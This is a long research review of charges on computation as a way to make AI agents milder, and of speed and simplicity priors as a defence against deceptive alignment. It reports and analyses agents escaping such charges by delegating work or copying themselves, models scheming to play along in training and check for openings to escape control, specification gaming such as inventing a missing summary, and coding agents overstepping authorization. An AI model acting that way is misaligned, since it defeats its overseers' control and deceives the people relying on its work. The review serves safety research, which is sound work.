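*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) begins with a game in which a player receives a random odd n-bit number and is asked whether it is prime. A right answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up pays $1. If computation is free, the player should work out the answer however long the number is. Most people would presumably give up once the number was long enough.

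Halpern and Pass let each player choose a program instead of a move. Every program has a complexity, which depends on its input and may represent running time, memory, program size or a combination of these. A player's utility can then depend on the complexities as well as the moves, and U − λC is one simple case.

Suppose the player pays a millionth of a dollar per division and knows only trial division, which tries every odd divisor up to the square root. Confirming that a 40-bit number is prime takes up to about 524,000 divisions, or 52 cents, which is less than the extra dollar that a right answer earns over giving up. At 42 bits the cost is $1.05, so the player should give up. A faster test that sometimes errs has to be right more than 99.9% of the time to beat giving up, even if it costs nothing to run.

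Halpern and Pass want to explain human behaviour and help people design better rules for games, not to restrain AI systems. But one of their examples, a version of rock-paper-scissors, is relevant to mild optimization. In it, the charge for a program that randomizes is one unit higher than the charge for a program that always makes the same move. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random one and carries a lower charge, so nobody randomizes. But every fixed move loses to another fixed move, so the game has no equilibrium. A charge for random bits would discourage a quantilizer's random choice in the same way.

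### Paying by the hour

In 2019 Linda Linsefors proposed that an AI system maximize

U(T) − λT

Here T is a moment in physical time, which the agent chooses, and U(T) is a bounded utility that depends only on the state of the world at that moment. The engineers set λ. As with any charge on a bounded utility, the agent never pays more than the difference between the highest and lowest possible utilities, Umax and Umin, so

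T ≤ (Umax − Umin)/λ

If utility lies between 0 and 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour, the agent never runs for more than 100 hours. With a fixed deadline of 100 hours, it would use all of them as long as each helped a little. With the charge, it can finish as soon as more time adds less than 0.01 utility per hour, and the engineers don't have to know in advance when that will be.

The proposal deals less well with what happens after time T. Only the world at T counts, so an agent that can't be certain T has passed keeps working in case it hasn't, however unlikely that becomes. Linsefors suggests adding a reward for having shut down by T, with people judging whether the agent and all its helpers are off. This gives up the penalty's attraction, which was that it needed no human judgement.

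### The ticket machine

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (Kinniment, 2022) notes that an agent's thinking is a physical process, such as activity on a chip. The agent's utility function can therefore refer to that process and penalize it.

Her example is a slot machine. For a fee c, it prints a ticket with a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The player can buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest. Each ticket stands for a plan, and the fee stands for the computation needed to devise and evaluate it.

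Suppose the best ticket so far is u.

1. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − u.
2. A ticket that beats it lies, on average, halfway between u and 1, so it adds (1 − u)/2.
3. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore (1 − u)²/2.
4. If c is larger than this, the player should stop.

Solving for u, the player stops once the best ticket reaches

1 − √(2c)

Looking further ahead doesn't change the rule. The fee stays the same and the expected gain never rises, so if the next ticket isn't worth buying, no later one is either.

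With c = 0.02, the threshold is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. One ticket in five reaches it, so the player buys five on average. The winning ticket averages 0.9, which leaves 0.8 after the fees. If c is above 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

The player maximizes expected utility throughout but behaves like a satisficer with a threshold of 0.8. Kinniment suggests this could make the agent more stable than one designed to satisfice, because it has no separate rule that it might drop.

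In this model the charge does reduce danger. If one plan in a million is again a cheat, this time with a perfect score of 1, the agent ends up with a cheat about five times in a million when the charge is c = 0.02. When c = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, it looks at nearly 50,000 plans on average and ends up with a cheat almost 5% of the time.

But the machine's setup makes it easy for the charge to work, because the agent is charged for every plan it considers, plans come up in random order, and only thinking is charged for. Kinniment calls her arguments rough and exploratory.

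### Who pays for choosing the program

Halpern and Pass don't charge players for finding out which program is best. They assume that the players already know, from experience or analysis.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, show that a charge on an agent's program can leave out the work of choosing that program. Suppose the agent must say whether a number is prime. If it chooses its program after seeing the number, the best choice is one that just prints the right answer, "prime" or "not prime". That program takes almost no steps. The agent does all the work of finding the answer when it chooses the program, and it isn't charged for that work. Their solution is to make the agent uncertain about what each program will print and how long it will take. They also allow a program's complexity to include how hard it is to find, but they leave open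 how to measure that.

In a trained AI system, training does most of this work, and the charge misses it even if training maximizes U − λC.

Planning raises a similar problem. A commenter on Linsefors's proposal asked whether the agent would still search for the best combination of plan and T, which would be far from mild. Linsefors starts the clock when the optimization starts, so the time a real agent spends choosing counts too. The agent must then decide how long to spend choosing, and that decision also takes time. Kinniment mentions this regress as one way real agents face a harder problem than her player, who needs only one line of algebra to find the threshold.

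### A quick plan can be an extreme one

Even if the agent finds the plan with the highest U − λT, nothing in the formula keeps that plan from doing harm. Take the agent that wants one car painted pink, with λ at 0.01 per hour. Booking a paint shop takes two days, for a charge of 0.48, while breaking into the shop tonight takes two hours, for a charge of 0.02. Without the charge, the two plans score about the same, and booking may even be more reliable. With the charge, the break-in scores about 0.46 higher.

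A charge on thinking alone doesn't reward haste in this way, but it doesn't favour moderate plans either. The ticket player accepts any ticket above 0.8, so it is as likely to end up with one between 0.98 and 1 as with one between 0.8 and 0.82. If the agent tends to think of extreme plans early, as in the paper-clip case, it stops at one of those.

If the charge for computation is high enough, the agent may do best to give up immediately. Kinniment describes an agent that solves a series of increasingly difficult puzzles. It might switch itself off once further computation isn't worthwhile, which could be after it has solved nearly all of them or before it has solved any.

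### Thinking, acting and reading

Kinniment expects that any practical charge would apply to all of an agent's computation, because it is hard to say where deciding ends and acting begins. A single charge would then have to control both how hard the agent looks for plans and which plans it prefers. She suggests designing systems in which carrying out a plan takes little computation, or about the same amount for every plan.

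The same price per token would fall mainly on thought in some jobs and partly on action in others. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compares settings that make a language model reason more or less. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, higher settings produce more text in almost the same number of turns, so the agent mostly thinks longer about the same actions. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the number of turns rises too, so the agent also acts more.

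More thinking can also lead to bolder actions. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents try to improve machine-learning procedures. The share of submissions that change the learning algorithm itself rises from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest. In the only group of agents that has the lowest setting, the median number of edited lines rises from 18 to 246, and the median number of trial evaluations from 4 to 16.

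This gives some support to the idea that less computation means tamer behaviour. But in that benchmark the bold changes were the useful ones, and 12 of the 19 failed submissions came from the two lowest settings.

Reading takes computation as well. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that has to guess a hidden bit from a series of unreliable signals and is charged for each signal it reads. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, a correct guess is worth 1, and the charge is 0.02 per signal. An agent that fixes the number of signals in advance does best to read five and ignore the rest. Halpern and colleagues use this behavior to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. An AI agent charged in this way might ignore a later message from its operators that something has gone wrong.

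### Getting the work done elsewhere

Linsefors prefers physical time to a count of operations partly because an agent can hand its work to another program. The agent's own step count would then stay low, but the measured time would still include everything up to when the work is done.

A charge on running time doesn't depend on how many machines are working, though. Suppose a search takes one computer 1,000 hours. At 0.01 per hour, the charge is 10, ten times the most the agent can gain. If the work divides evenly among 10,000 computers, it takes six minutes and the charge is 0.001. So the agent has a strong reason to acquire computers, and mild optimization should prevent an agent from gathering resources without limit.

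A broader charge could cover all the computation the agent causes. Kinniment doubts that anyone can specify such a charge well. It would have to cover computation by the agent's helpers and successors, but not all the thinking people do in the future.

She has a different argument for why a leaky charge might still work. Until an agent delegates something, it is charged for its thinking, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If most of the good-enough plans don't involve delegation, it will probably pick one of those and never find the leak.

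Kinniment also explains why this protection wears off. Once the agent escapes the charge, it no longer has any reason to be mild, and it maximizes from then on. The ticket machine can put numbers on this. Suppose one plan in 5,000 gets around the charge, and the agent always takes such a plan when it finds one. With a fee of 0.02 it looks at about five plans per decision, so the chance of escape is 0.1% each time. Over 1,000 decisions this becomes

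1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the total below 1%, the chance per decision has to stay below about one in 100,000.

Partial escapes speed this up. If the agent finds a way to cut the fee to a hundredth of its size, its threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.98. It then looks at about 50 plans per decision, which raises the chance of finding a full escape to about 1% each time. Kinniment warns that this kind of feedback could produce sharp changes in behaviour that are hard to anticipate.

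The argument also assumes that escapes are rare among the plans an agent thinks of, but delegation is a familiar idea. Language-model agents routinely call tools and start other agents, so moving work outside the machine could be the first escape they think of. One reader of Kinniment's post asked whether the agent would just build a copy of itself without the charge. She replied that the self-protection argument was meant for such cases, but it only makes them less likely.

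Arbital sets a far stricter condition for an agent that merely looks mild. All of its thinking would have to run locally, on known algorithms that don't maximize, and it couldn't set up any outside computation more complicated than a pocket calculator.

### The Levin cost of the same agents

A designer could instead charge these agents λ times the Levin cost of their run. The prime-number player would then pay for its program length plus the logarithm of the number of divisions. At one cent per bit, confirming a 200-bit prime by trial division adds 99 cents, so the player should do it for the extra dollar, even though it would take about 20 trillion years at a billion divisions per second. The charge of a millionth of a dollar per division stopped the same player at 42 bits.

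The ticket player's behaviour changes too. If the total charge for n tickets is 0.02 log₂ n, each new ticket adds less to the charge than the one before, so the player becomes choosier the longer it searches:

| Tickets bought so far | Stops at, with a flat fee of 0.02 | Stops at, with a total charge of 0.02 log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | at least 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.80 | at least 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.80 | at least 0.98 |
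| 1,000 | 0.80 | at least 0.99 |

The last column gives only lower limits because buying a ticket can be worthwhile just to reach the cheaper ones. Since no ticket pays more than 1, the player still stops eventually, but with unbounded payoffs the player might never stop, as in the earlier example with the best of n plans.

*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) includes a planning cost in each agent's utility and has the agent stop when further planning adds less value than it costs. Its proof that this rule is optimal requires the cost to be convex, meaning that each extra unit of planning adds at least as much to the cost as the one before. The proof therefore doesn't cover a logarithmic cost, where each extra unit adds less than the one before.

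The Levin cost weakens the bad incentives that the other charges create. If the meter counts the steps on all machines, splitting a search among 10,000 computers saves nothing. If it counts only elapsed time, the split saves about 13 bits. At 0.01 per bit, that is 0.13, compared with almost 10 under the hourly charge. The agent therefore has much less reason to acquire computers or to hurry. It also has less reason to escape, but only because the charge it would avoid is small, at 40 bits for a trillion steps.

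Unlike a charge on time, the Levin cost is also high for programs that contain large lookup tables. Storing a list of which odd 40-bit numbers are prime would add about 275 billion bits to the program. The program that just prints "prime" still has a very low Levin cost, because it is short and fast.

### Planners and habits trained under a charge

Several researchers have trained agents with a charge for computation or something like it. *Dynamic Thinker* (Wang, 2025) modifies Thinker, a planning program that explores possible moves in a search tree for a fixed number of steps before making a real one. Wang adds an action that ends the search, charges a small amount for every step, and uses reinforcement learning to balance the benefit of searching longer against the charge.

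In the test, the agent chooses which of nine items, with different weights and values, to pack in a knapsack that holds 20 pounds. A perfect solution earns 1, plus a bonus of 1 in another version of the task. The table compares Wang's agent with the best version of Thinker that uses a fixed number of steps. The returns are shown after subtracting the charge.

| Task | Charge per step | Return, Wang's agent | Steps per move | Return, best fixed search | Steps per move |
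|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0001 | 0.981 | 7.9 | 0.962 | 19 |
| Plain | 0.002 | 0.933 | 3.0 | 0.900 | 9 |
| With bonus | 0.002 | 1.899 | 6.9 | 1.839 | 13 |
| With bonus | 0.008 | 1.212 | 3.8 | 1.600 | 9 |

The charge reduces search as intended, and on the plain task a higher charge reduces it further. But on the bonus task, the agent with the highest charge searches so little that it does much worse than fixed search, even by the objective it was trained on. A high charge probably discourages search before an agent has learned what search is good for.

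Wang leaves the 6.4 million real moves of training out of the charge because the study concerns the computation that trained agents use when they run. The task also has no extreme solution for a milder agent to avoid, since everyone wants the best packing.

Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, charge for something else. Their agent pays when its action in a particular situation departs from its usual habits:

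reward − β (log π(a|s) − log p(a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, p(a) is how often it takes that action overall, and β sets the size of the charge. If the agent moves right a quarter of the time overall but always moves right in one particular situation, the charge for each move in that situation is β log 4, or about 1.4β.

The experiments covered 51 prices between 0 and 5 in two small grid worlds, one with holes in the ice and one with a cliff. Higher prices gave simpler policies and lower returns. When the layout of the hazards changed, agents with simpler policies lost less at first, but they also ended up with lower returns.

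Robustness to change is closer to safety than packing efficiency is. But these agents may have lost less partly because they had less to lose. The penalty also doesn't count computation. Wu and Sims calculate reaction times from the penalty with a formula and don't measure how long the program takes to choose.

### Shorter reasoning

Most recent work on penalizing computation concerns reasoning models, which often generate far more thinking tokens than they need. The simplest method subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward during training. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) tried this on the small model Llama-3.2-1B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 per token. On grade-school maths problems, the average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

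Training improved the model's score on its objective, although the paper presents the result as a failure of length penalties. Accuracy minus the charge rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 before training to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209 afterwards. Using 49 fewer tokens reduced the charge by 0.245, which outweighed the 0.183 drop in accuracy.

A larger model shows the same trade-off. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports results on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The ordinary model used 6,595 tokens on average and solved 60% of the problems, while a version trained with a length penalty used 5,599 and solved 51.25%. When the ordinary model was instead steered towards shorter answers as it wrote them, it used 5,611 tokens and solved 54.17%.

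More selective penalties seem to avoid the loss. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each step of reasoning raises the probability of the right answer, and penalizes the least useful steps most. It reports shortening reasoning by 64.3% and raising accuracy by 5.7%. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length, instead of subtracting a penalty, and claims to cut token use by over 40% without loss. It also warns against cutting too much where people need the full reasoning to check an answer.

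These are good results for efficiency, but they are evidence against using token counts to measure optimization. If a model can drop almost two thirds of its reasoning tokens and get better answers, most of those tokens weren't contributing to the search. A penalty can remove them and leave the model optimizing as hard as before.

Choosing λ is difficult. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) rewards a model separately for accuracy and for brevity. Answers became excessively long both when brevity had less weight than accuracy and when it had more. Even when brevity had more weight, the accuracy reward dominated because it was on a larger scale. Raising λ might therefore not have shortened the answers.

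Telling an agent about a price isn't enough either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studies agents that keep querying a source after judging its results useless. When told their budget, the agents stopped near the deadline instead of when the evidence justified stopping. Given permission to answer without evidence, one model answered too early on 55% of the questions where the source would have recovered after three failures.

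*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closest to charging for deliberation alone. Its method, StreamStop, learns when a partial chain of reasoning already leads to the same action as a reference answer, and it discounts the reward according to how much reasoning the agent used. The method is meant to keep the agent's actions the same, so to the extent that it succeeds, an agent that would have taken an extreme action still takes it, but after less reasoning.

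### Does less thinking mean less cheating?

The results for these planners, policies and reasoning models concern returns, accuracy and length. None of them measures whether an agent's plans became milder.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to the question, although it varies the amount of reasoning directly instead of charging for it. Specification gaming means scoring well by doing something the designers didn't intend. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and it can get full marks by inventing a summary of the missing article. In another, it can reach a sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

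Six models gamed their tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, high effort meant 16,000 reasoning tokens and low effort meant 2,480. The effect was weak, and the error bars overlap for three of the six models. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. The two Claude models gamed their tasks as often or more often with no reasoning.

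They offer two explanations. Thinking gives a model that cheats on impulse a chance to reconsider, but it helps a model that cheats by working out how the scoring works. The case for an effort penalty relies on the second explanation. The evidence so far supports that case only slightly, and suggests that a penalty high enough to stop a model from thinking altogether could make some models worse.

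Training had a clearer effect than reasoning effort. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often. Developers usually add length penalties during this kind of training, so an experiment would have to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

Mildness also includes doing no more than the task requires, which researchers can measure too. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) gives coding agents harmless tasks and records actions that go beyond what the user authorized. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when the instructions didn't state the limits, and in none when they did. Running the paper's 500 scenarios on agents trained at several values of λ would show whether a charge for computation makes them milder.

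## Preferring short or fast programs when choosing among trained models

Developers can also penalize candidate models for program length and running time during training. Training a neural network is roughly a search through programs, and many programs may do equally well on the training data. Which one the search settles on depends on its inductive biases, which favor some programs over others. Developers could try to shift these biases towards short programs, fast programs, or a mixture of the two. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished model can think for as long as its hardware allows.

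Program length no longer cancels out, as it does for a running agent, because candidate models differ in length as well as speed.

Researchers who discuss this kind of penalty also have a different purpose. They mostly want to prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model has a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well in training only to stop them from changing that goal.

### What a deceptive model has to work out

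An honest model, which simply wants to do the task, can start on it at once. A deceptive model first has to work out that doing the task serves its other goal. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, lists three kinds of extra reasoning:

- Deciding to play along. The model has to conclude that it should do well in training, and predict what that involves.
- Checking for an opening. It has to judge whether it could now escape human control, and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap.
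- Undermining its overseers. If it hides flaws in the code it writes, for example, it also has to avoid detection and keep its excuses consistent.

Deception takes steps that an honest model could use for the task, so training that favours speed should disfavour the deceptive model.

The extra steps may be few, however. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could easily notice that playing along serves its goals. He expects the model to find it harder to check when it can safely stop playing along if overseers keep setting traps. But a model far more capable than its overseers might still fool them easily.

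A similar argument applies to getting a model to report what it knows. Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) compares two ways for a model to answer questions. A "direct translator" looks up the answer in the model's own knowledge, while a "human imitator" works out what a human would believe. Looking up an answer seems faster than simulating a person's reasoning, especially if the model has already done the relevant computation. But the more a model knows, the more there is to search, so at some point simulating the human could be faster.

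### A short goal and a lot of reasoning

A preference for short programs seems to favour deception. Hubinger gives the argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019):

1. A powerful optimizer with a simple goal can be a very short program.
2. For a sufficiently complex task, the shortest program that does it well is probably an optimizer of this kind.
3. Many such optimizers would gain from being selected, because they could pursue their own goals later. They therefore do well in training whatever those goals are.
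4. Most simple goals aren't the intended one, so the shortest program probably has a different goal.

Suppose a general planner takes a million bits, the intended goal takes 10,000, and some simple goal takes 100. The honest model, made of the planner and the intended goal, is then 1,010,000 bits long, while the deceptive model, made of the planner and the simple goal, is 1,000,100. The deceptive model doesn't need to store the intended goal because it can work out from its surroundings what its trainers want, just as a short program that uses exhaustive search computes what a longer one would store.

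The size of this advantage depends on how many bits it takes to specify a goal. A large model probably already has a concept of what humans would approve of, and may need only a pointer to that concept to make it a goal. In that case, Carlsmith thinks the advantage is small and perhaps negligible. Carlsmith also complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and in what sense training selects for it.

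### Storing the goal or working it out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) combines the two preferences. It compares three programs that share the same planner:

| Program | What it stores | What it does in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | a close stand-in for the intended goal | pursues that goal |
| Simple deceptive | the simplest possible goal | works out that it should pursue the intended goal, and what that goal is |
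| Fast deceptive | both goals and a test for being in training | runs the test, then pursues one of the goals |

The test could be to look for the factors of RSA-2048, a number so hard to factor that developers couldn't fake a situation in which the factors are known. The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so any mixture of preferences for short and fast programs favors the honest one.

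That leaves the honest and simple deceptive programs. Let Δ be the extra bits the honest program needs to store its goal, τ the extra steps the simple deceptive program needs to work it out, and T the steps that both take otherwise. If training minimizes program length plus f(t), it favours the honest program when

f(T + τ) − f(T) > Δ

In the example above, Δ is 9,900 bits. If each step counts as one bit, the honest program is preferred when working out the goal takes more than 9,900 steps. Under Levin's rule, the condition becomes log₂(1 + τ/T) > 9,900, so working out the goal would have to multiply the running time by about 2^9,900. Levin's rule therefore favours the simple deceptive program in practically every case.

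*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* argues, without assuming a particular rate, that storing a fact should usually carry a smaller penalty than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several candidates before it finds the right one. Its evidence is chess software, where matching a few years of human improvements to the search heuristics takes an exponential increase in computing power. The post calls this intuition vague and suggests using current models to measure how long it takes to rederive a given fact.

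The post also proposes a training method that avoids having to set how much program length counts against running time. The developers let the network run only a few times per action, then raise the limit gradually until the network performs well. At each limit, training should find roughly the shortest program that finishes in time, which is the program whose length K^t measures.

The size of each increase in the step limit can determine which program training selects. Suppose the limit is 900 steps, the honest program needs 910, and the simple deceptive one needs 950. If the limit rises by 20 steps at a time, it reaches 920, and only the honest program fits. If it rises by 100, it reaches 1,000, both programs fit, and training selects the deceptive one because it is shorter.

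Memory that lasts from one episode to the next weakens the speed argument. A model that takes a million steps to work out the intended goal, then stores it for a million episodes, averages only about one extra step per episode.

The argument also compares only finished programs. The post sets aside the possibility that a model picks up a bad goal early in training, before it knows that it is in training, and later starts protecting that goal. The honest program's stored goal could also be wrong, since it may match the intended goal in training but differ from it elsewhere.

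### The slowest input or the average one

A model can take different numbers of steps on different inputs. *Musings on the Speed Prior* mentions defining a model's running time as either the largest number of steps it takes on any input or the average over a particular distribution of inputs.

Suppose half of the training tasks are easy and take 100 steps, and the other half are hard and take 1,000. A deceptive model spends 50 extra steps scheming, but only on easy tasks. This raises its average from 550 steps to 575 but leaves its maximum at 1,000, so an average-case preference disfavours the model and a worst-case preference doesn't.

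An average-case preference can barely penalize rare scheming. If the model schemes for 1,000 steps on one input in a million, its average rises by only a thousandth of a step. If that input is one of the hard tasks, the model's maximum rises from 1,000 steps to 2,000, which a worst-case preference would penalize heavily.

An ordinary feedforward network sends every input through the same layers, so limiting its depth amounts to a worst-case preference, even if developers raise the limit step by step. On an easy input, the network can use the layers the task doesn't need for something else without penalty. An average-case preference requires models that can stop early, as reasoning models do. The per-token penalties that developers use in training reasoning models are close to an average-case preference.

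### Fast programs in new situations

A strong preference for speed can favour programs that work only on the training data. In the extreme case, the fastest program is a table of the right answers, which is useless for any input not in the table.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives an example with spheres bouncing in a box. During training, most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A short program would check every pair for collisions, because a rule that covers all pairs is simpler than one with exceptions. With 1,000 spheres, that is 499,500 pairs. If each sphere has ten neighbours, a program that checks only neighbours checks 5,000 pairs, about a hundredth of the work. But it misses collisions once the spheres mix and start hitting others.

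A fast program may replace a loop with a fixed number of repeated steps, so it fails on any input that needs more.

More varied training data would help. If the spheres mix during training, a program that ignores distant pairs makes mistakes, so training selects against it. Hubinger points out that preferring both speed and simplicity should generalize better than preferring speed alone. But the preference for simplicity brings back the advantage of a short goal.

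Experiments on double descent give another reason for doubt. As a network gets larger, its errors on new data typically fall, then rise to a peak near the size where it first fits all its training data, then fall again. If size is a good stand-in for running time, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one at the peak.

Hubinger replies that developers could penalize depth instead of total size, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. One commenter disputes the objection itself, because double-descent experiments vary width, which hardly affects a network's speed. But depth measures worst-case time, so penalizing it wouldn't select against a model that schemes on easy inputs.

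### Can the smallest circuit be deceptive?

The fastest program for a task would seem to have no steps to spare for deception. In *Open question*, Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, meaning the loop-free network of logic gates with the fewest gates, could still be a daemon. He uses "daemon" for an algorithm with its own goals that predicts well only as long as doing so serves them.

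One could try to rule this out by showing how to remove the deceptive part of any such circuit, leaving a smaller one that still works. But Christiano points out that if the deceptive part is obfuscated, so that nobody can tell what it does, no efficient procedure could produce the smaller circuit. The smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show this without an efficient way to find it.

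Hubinger argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit can be deceptive, because it may do some machine learning of its own:

1. Take a large set of tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". Suppose that the smallest circuit for the whole set searches for a model that fits the examples, and then runs that model.
2. Suppose that for at least one of the tasks, the search finds a deceptive model.
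3. Combine the tasks into one big task, whose starting state determines which of the original tasks comes up.
4. The smallest circuit for the big task is the same circuit as before, so it runs a deceptive model on at least one input.

Hubinger makes the second assumption because the fastest search doesn't find the fastest model. Levin search shows how this can happen. If a 10-bit program solves a problem in 1,000 steps and a 100-bit program solves it in 10, Levin search finds the slower one first, because its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is about 20, compared with 103 for the faster one. The preference for small circuits applies to the whole circuit, including the search, but doesn't make the search itself select small circuits. A fast search probably favours short programs, which we should expect to be deceptive if the simplicity argument is right.

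The proof's conclusion depends almost entirely on the two assumptions. As one commenter noticed, the formal part uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other property of a circuit.

Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning to recognize images because they can't write the program directly, not because learning is the fastest way to do it. The smallest circuit, the commenter said, might have good answers or heuristics built in and never search. Hubinger replied that stored answers take up more room as the number of tasks grows, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. His example was finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. With enough such functions, a method that keeps stepping downhill should take up less room than a table of answers.

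That reply works better for circuits than for programs. A circuit's size includes every gate, even those that don't matter for the current input, whereas a program's running time includes only the steps it takes on that input. A program can look up an answer in the earlier table of a million 16-bit answers in about 20 steps, but if the answers have no pattern, a circuit needs hundreds of thousands of gates to hold them. A preference for small circuits could therefore favour learning even where a preference for fast programs favours the table, so Hubinger's result doesn't settle the question for programs.

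According to *Musings on the Speed Prior*, circuit size has the practical advantage of measuring both computation and description length through the number of gates, so it doesn't require choosing how to weigh one against the other. Running time alone can't define a probability distribution over programs, because infinitely many programs can have the same running time. Adding length solves this, but requires choosing that weighting. Hubinger adds that nobody knows whether the balance circuit size strikes prevents deception.

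He concludes that preferring speed can't be a full solution, though it might be part of one. Preferring simplicity has a similar weakness, since the simplest search doesn't necessarily look for the simplest model.

### A tenth of a percent of the computation

Carlsmith tries to quantify the tradeoff between speed and simplicity. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 sequential steps per input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, a deceptive model uses about 0.1% of its computation on that decision. He also assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model, so a deceptive model with a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of its parameters. He thinks it would be strange for the smaller percentage to matter more, and guesses that the speed disadvantage outweighs the simplicity advantage.

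Comparing percentages is itself a choice of exchange rate, and other rates can reverse the result. At 16 bits per parameter, a million parameters take up 16 million bits. Ten steps are about one layer, which has a billion parameters and performs about two billion operations per token. This gives the following charges:

| Exchange rate | Charge for the extra reasoning | Charge for the more complicated goal | Favours |
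|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 0.1% | 0.0001% | honest model |
| Levin's logarithm | 0.0014 bits | 16 million bits | deceptive model |
| One bit per operation | 2 billion bits | 16 million bits | honest model |

Carlsmith mentions other rough estimates that put the saving from a simpler goal at about 100 parameters. That is 1,600 bits, so Levin's rate would still favour the deceptive model. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't do these calculations, and the rate at which it actually trades program length against running time may not be constant.

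Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy". A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, which would slow it down little or not at all. It might also store the conclusion that it should play along, which would save steps but take up memory or parameters, making the program longer rather than slower.

Training may not be sensitive enough to be affected by a 0.1% difference. Developers' choices about when to stop training, or how much reasoning a model can write out, could matter far more.

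Developers can make deception require more steps. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their access to computation, and making them plan in text that people can read. These measures could also make the models less capable. Better traps are more targeted, because they lengthen the checking that only a deceptive model has to do.

### Charging a world-model for memory

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) penalize an agent's candidate world models for memory use instead of running time. Their theoretical agent works in a sealed room with a human operator, who enters observations and rewards. The agent tries to maximize its reward in the current episode only, and opening the door ends the episode. That episode's rewards are therefore final before the agent can affect anything outside, so outside power can't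 increase them.

But the agent has to learn this. It starts with many world-models, programs that predict its observations and rewards, and plans with whichever is most probable given its experience. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator enters. In another, it is the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer, which somebody could alter after leaving the room. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both models fit the past equally well. An agent that believed the memory-cell model might trick the operator into tampering with the cell.

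Cohen and colleagues therefore choose a prior that favours the harmless model. Each world-model can use unlimited memory between episodes, but only ℓ cells of memory during one. Its prior weight is proportional to

β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1

The negative logarithm of this weight is ℓ · log₂(1/β), a penalty that grows linearly with memory. If β is 1/1,024, each cell adds 10 bits, so a world-model that needs 100 more cells than an otherwise similar one starts out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable.

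The harmless model only has to track the room during an episode. It can compute what happened outside afterward, when memory use isn't penalized. The memory-cell model has to compute, during the episode, what happens outside in order to predict a reward, so it should need extra memory.

The safety result depends on that "should". Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode helped to cause. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true one. The proof then takes three steps:

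1. If β is small enough, the agent will very probably reach a point after which it never again plans with a world-model that uses more memory than the true one.
2. The world-model it plans with also becomes as accurate as required.
3. By the assumption, an accurate world-model that uses no more memory than the true one is benign.

The probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign world-models therefore approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem does not establish how small β must be to reach a given probability.

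The evidence for the assumption is indirect. Among learning agents with above-median scores on the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public ranking on simple simulated tasks, Cohen and colleagues found that memory use rises with the size of the environment. This suggests that modelling a larger system takes more memory, but it doesn't test the important case, in which a harmful world-model might describe the room slightly less precisely and use the cells it saves to model the outside. The assumption excludes such a model by requiring very high accuracy, without specifying how high.

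According to the edit history of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the post that introduced the agent, the prior originally depended on the length of the world-model's program, and later on its number of internal states. The version published in February 2020 used memory instead, and replaced the assumptions that went with the earlier priors.

The result also requires the agent's world-models to include the true world, which makes the agent far too slow to build. The result covers only the long run, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal reasons to expect the agent to be safe before then.

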